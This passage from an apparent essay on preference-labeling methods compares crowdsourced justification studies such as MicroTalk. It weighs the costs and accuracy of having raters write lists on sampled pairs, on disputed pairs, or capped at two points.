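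The closest comparison is *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), in which workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. Some workers only answered. Others also wrote a justification and could change their answer after reading an argument for the opposite one. Workers who only answered took a median of 15 minutes for twenty sentences, while those in the full procedure took 25.

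In a preliminary experiment, workers who had to justify their answers were right 66% of the time before they reconsidered, compared with 59% for workers who only answered. When the team compared the two procedures on equal budgets, buying more simple answers never raised accuracy above 65%, because most workers made the same mistakes. The full procedure reached 84% when the researchers kept only workers who wrote complex justifications. The original paper reports that the full procedure was a better use of the budget than more labels, although Kutlu and colleagues cite the experiment as showing the opposite.

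The test favoured argument in two ways, though. The researchers picked twenty of the hardest sentences from an earlier project, on which a majority vote was likely to fail. The right answer was also "yes" for all twenty, so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have looked like an improvement. The result is also weak evidence of what a list alone would achieve, because the justifications came after the first answers and the 84% depended on counterarguments and selected workers.

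The search experiment gives a simpler comparison because the excerpt added little time. Three judgments with excerpts came close to 90% accuracy, while five without reached 84–86%. At the speeds of experienced workers, the three judgments take 87 seconds in total and the five take 135. However, some of the experiment's accuracy figures are inconsistent with each other, and the saving may not carry over to preference labels because finding a passage is easier than weighing two responses.

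### Cheaper ways to list

A developer could require lists for a random sample of pairs. If listing triples the time per label, requiring it for 10% of pairs adds only 20% to the total labeling time. The sample can't correct the labels on the other 90%, but if some raters also label the sampled pairs without listing, the developer can compare the two sets of labels to see whether listing changes them. WebGPT reports no separate results for its own 10%.

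Developers could also ask for lists only on close calls. Raters shouldn't decide which calls are close, because they could then avoid the list by answering "much better". The developer could collect two quick labels for each pair and ask a third rater for a listed label only when the first two disagree. If raters are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the first two disagree on 42% of pairs, so a pair takes the equivalent of 3.26 quick labels on average. If the listed label is right 80% of the time, including on these disputed pairs, final accuracy is 82.6%. Listing on every pair would take the equivalent of three quick labels per pair and give 80% accuracy.

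But asking for lists only when raters disagree works badly when they share a bias. On the flattering pairs in the table above, two quick raters would both choose the wrong response 49% of the time, and in those cases nobody would be asked to write a list.

Drapeau and colleagues considered asking for reasons only after a disagreement, but chose to ask the first worker straight away because this wastes at most one request per question. According to Kutlu and colleagues, Chang's image-labelling team, which saw no gain from justifications alone, asked for them only where people disagreed. Nobody seems to have published a test of either approach with lists written before preference labels.

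Zaidan and colleagues suggest asking for reasons only when an annotator chooses one of the rarer labels. They didn't test this, and it would give annotators an incentive to avoid those labels. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge and another make the corrections, which removes that incentive. For preference labels, though, the person choosing would lose any benefit of writing the list.

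A limit of two points per response would save time more directly. At 5 to 13 seconds a phrase, marking two phrases instead of eight would save about 30 to 80 seconds per film review. This limit also appears to be untested on preference labels, and it could stop some raters too early. Omar's two points for Response A were its supportive tone and its encouragement to save, so he would reach the limit before he had looked at the interest rate.
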